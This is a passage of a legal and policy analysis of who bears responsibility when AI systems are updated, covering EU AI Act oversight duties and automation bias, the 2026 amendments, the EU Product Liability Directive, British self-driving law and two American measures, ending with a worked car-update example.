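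A hospital that substantially modifies the software itself, for example by retraining it outside the planned limits, takes on the developer's duties for the new system. This follows Calabresi's principle fairly closely, since the hospital chose the new data and is better able to test the result. The hospital will need information from the original developer, which must cooperate. The 2026 amendments allow authorities to fine developers that fail to do so.

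### An overseer with authority, or only the title

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

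These rules meet some of the conditions for a fair duty to check. A clinician who can't disregard the sepsis score, or whose "stop" button does nothing, can't exercise the oversight the Act requires. A hospital also can't appoint an untrained person as the overseer. The support requirement might cover time and access to outcome data, but the text doesn't mention either. The two articles also don't require anyone to tell the overseer about an update.

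Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could train a clinician for a day, give her written authority to overrule the software, and assign her so many patients that she rarely has time to question it. She would have competence, training and authority on paper, but it would be open to dispute whether she had the necessary support.

The Act doesn't specify how many people must check an AI system's output in a hospital, but it is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance from their faces or other features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate.

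Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that this appears to be the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch because the developer must make this awareness possible, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace and depends partly on workload, training and fatigue, which the developer doesn't control. They propose reading Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers must deal with the causes within their control.

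Developers might treat the duty as one of notifying users, for instance by adding a sentence about over-reliance to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also see a risk that a developer could design warnings that make overseers reject too many correct outputs. This would look cautious, but the extra mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected.

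Enforcement would be difficult too. One wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, because a careful person can also be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the information overseers received or check the timing of their decisions for signs of inattention. A log showing that a clinician approved 60 scores in three minutes would be some evidence of inattention, but it might equally be evidence that the hospital was understaffed.

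Experts may also disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose developer promises that the selection rate for women will be at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 per cent, which breaks the promise. But picking one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such thresholds. Without an agreed answer, it is hard to prove that the overseer deferred too much to the machine.

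They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias. This would give inspectors a firmer test than whether a warning exists, but it would not give hospitals more clinicians.

### The amendments of 2026

Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

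| Rule | Position after the amendment |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Post-market monitoring plan | Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
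| AI literacy | Organisations must support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level |

The duties apply to systems already on sale only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A developer that lawfully sells one unit of a medical system before 2 August 2028 can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

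This is convenient for manufacturers, but it leaves out systems that get worse without being redesigned. A locked sepsis model could become steadily less accurate as patients changed and still stay outside the high-risk rules. A significant redesign to repair it would bring the full set of duties, so some developers may leave an old model alone, at least where medical device law doesn't force them to act. The 2030 deadline for public authorities limits the problem, though it is unclear whether every hospital would count as one.

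The amendment could also reduce the Act's role in medicine. The Commission may limit particular duties where product legislation already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. This would spare developers duplicate paperwork. The effect on clinicians would depend on whether equal protection had to include their ability to understand and overrule the software, or only the safety of the device.

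The EU AI Act originally required developers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The amended Act requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The European Union explains in the amendment that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones. An employer that offers a suitable course would probably comply even if some staff learned little from it.

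The separate duty to assign trained overseers to high-risk systems remains, which limits the loss. No similar duty covers people who use other systems at work, such as a programmer with a coding agent.

### Product liability and control through updates

The AI Act gives an injured patient no right to damages. She would have to seek them under national law or the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products, so the patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

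The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, whether it is installed on a device or provided over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

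Under the older law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The directive also removes this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer keeps control as long as it supplies updates, is able to supply them, or authorises someone else to do so. If a sepsis model was safe in 2027 and an update made it unsafe in 2029, its developer could therefore be liable for the 2029 version.

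The same rule applies if the developer fails to provide an update needed for safety. This partly answers the objection that liability discourages updates, because a developer can also be liable for leaving a dangerous version in use. And under the directive, the release of an improved version is not enough on its own to show that the old one was defective.

A patient would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. The directive helps her in three steps:

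1. If she presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it.

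The company may rebut either presumption. For a missed case of sepsis, the most useful evidence would be the developer's comparison of the old and new versions. If the developer never compared them, it may have nothing to disclose. Running the patient's data through the old version could show whether it would have warned the clinician, but it is unclear whether a rule about existing evidence would let a court order a new test.

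Contract terms can't exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person. Anthropic's liability cap, for example, would not bind a consumer whose claim fell under the directive. But the directive covers only certain people and losses.

| Loss | Can the person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient suffers injury, or medically recognised psychological harm, because of defective software | Yes |
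| An update wipes a family's photographs | Yes, for the lost data |
| A coding agent deletes a programmer's work database | No, because the data was for professional use |
| A hospital pays staff to investigate a bad update | No, because only natural persons can claim |
| A tenant loses money because a chatbot was wrong about rent | No, because this is purely financial loss |

Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim under the directive either. The directive also does not treat information as a product, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is only information or a sign of defective software.

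The directive benefits clinicians mainly indirectly, because a patient with a realistic claim against the developer has less reason to pursue only the clinician. Lawton and colleagues described that danger in English law. The directive does not stop a patient from suing the hospital for negligence. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate AI liability proposal that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, so each country's law still governs those claims.

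Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law. The German justice ministry, for instance, published a draft bill in September 2025. One private party generally can't enforce a directive directly against another, so if a country misses the deadline, claimants there would have to rely on existing law, which courts would interpret as far as possible in line with the directive.

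The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. According to the preamble, however, a product counts as entering the market again when an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it. A minor update to a car sold in 2025 would probably leave it under the old law, but one that gave it the ability to drive itself might not.

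### The British "user-in-charge"

The UK has gone further in relieving users of a duty to supervise, though only for vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise cars in Great Britain that can drive themselves safely and legally. A car qualifies only if nobody needs to monitor it or its surroundings to be ready to intervene immediately. Tesla's supervised system would not qualify, because its driver has to watch the road.

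When an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat becomes the *user-in-charge*. She is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, including dangerous or careless driving, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and whether children are wearing seat belts. She must also be ready to take over if the car asks her to. The request must give her enough time to do so, and she is responsible for the driving again once that time ends, so a handover less than one second before impact could not make her responsible.

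An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. Its duty continues after the sale, so the car must still meet the safety test after each update. If it doesn't, the regulator can demand changes, impose fines, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It is also a crime for the company to withhold or misstate safety information, and senior managers can be personally liable.

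Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, without their first having to find the fault in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

The 2018 Act does leave one update duty with the owner. An insurer may limit what it pays an insured person who failed to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety, and it may be able to recover from her what it paid to others. This seems a fair use of Calabresi's principle, because installing the update takes her almost no effort. It would be unfair if the notice didn't explain why the update mattered, but a court could consider that when deciding whether she should have known.

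Drivers can't yet rely on the immunity. In June 2025 the government planned to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, though it brought forward pilots of commercial self-driving passenger services to spring 2026. Much depends on regulations that were still under consultation at the time, including the principles for judging whether a car is safe enough.

### Two American measures

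California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A developer could not, for example, defend a bad update by saying that the model learned the behaviour on its own.

California's law stops defendants from blaming the AI, but it does not settle how responsibility is divided among the people and organisations involved. It applies to users and deployers as well as developers, and it does not make the developer liable. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault, so a company could still claim that the clinician should have noticed the problem.

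In New York City, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have had an independent auditor test the tools for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. This puts the duty on the deployer, which may have to get the data from the developer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audit reports on the websites of only 18 of 391 employers. Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that their tools fall outside it.

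A yearly audit also suits a stable tool better than a changing one. If a developer replaces the model the week after the audit, the employer may spend almost a year relying on results for a version it no longer uses. Requiring an audit after each significant update, as well as every year, would fix this but cost more.

### One failed update under EU and British rules

Suppose it is 2029 and the postponed rules are in force. Overnight, a manufacturer updates the software in a car bought the year before. As in the earlier driving example, the car now starts slowing 60 metres before a roundabout instead of 100, which is too late on a wet road. The next morning it hits a cyclist and breaks her leg.

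| | Britain, car authorised to drive itself | Britain, driver must supervise | EU member state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compensates the cyclist? | The car's insurer, which can pursue the manufacturer | The driver's insurer, if the driver was negligent | The manufacturer, if the car was defective; national law may also give a claim against the motor insurer |
| Who could face prosecution for the driving? | Not the user-in-charge, unless an exception applies | The driver | Depends on national traffic law |
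| Who answers to a regulator for the update? | The authorised self-driving entity | The manufacturer, under ordinary vehicle rules | The manufacturer, under vehicle-approval rules more than the AI Act |

The cars in the two British columns could run nearly identical software, but the government has authorised only one of them to drive without supervision. The user-in-charge of that car could have been reading a book. The driver of the other had a duty to watch the road, and she may have had two or three seconds to realise that the car was not slowing as usual. The cyclist could try to sue the manufacturer as well, but British product liability law still applies to the product as it was when supplied, so a later update is a difficult basis for a claim.

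In the EU, the cyclist would sue the manufacturer under the new directive. The manufacturer controlled the update, so it could not defend itself by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory. She could ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the braking tests for both versions. The driver's inattention would not reduce what the manufacturer owed her, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for a third party's contribution. The manufacturer might try to recover part of the money from the driver under national law.

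If the driver was also injured, her own claim would be weaker, because a court could reduce or refuse her compensation if her carelessness helped cause the crash. The court would have to decide how much care it could reasonably expect from someone whose car had braked at 100 metres every day until that morning, and whether the manufacturer had told her about the change.
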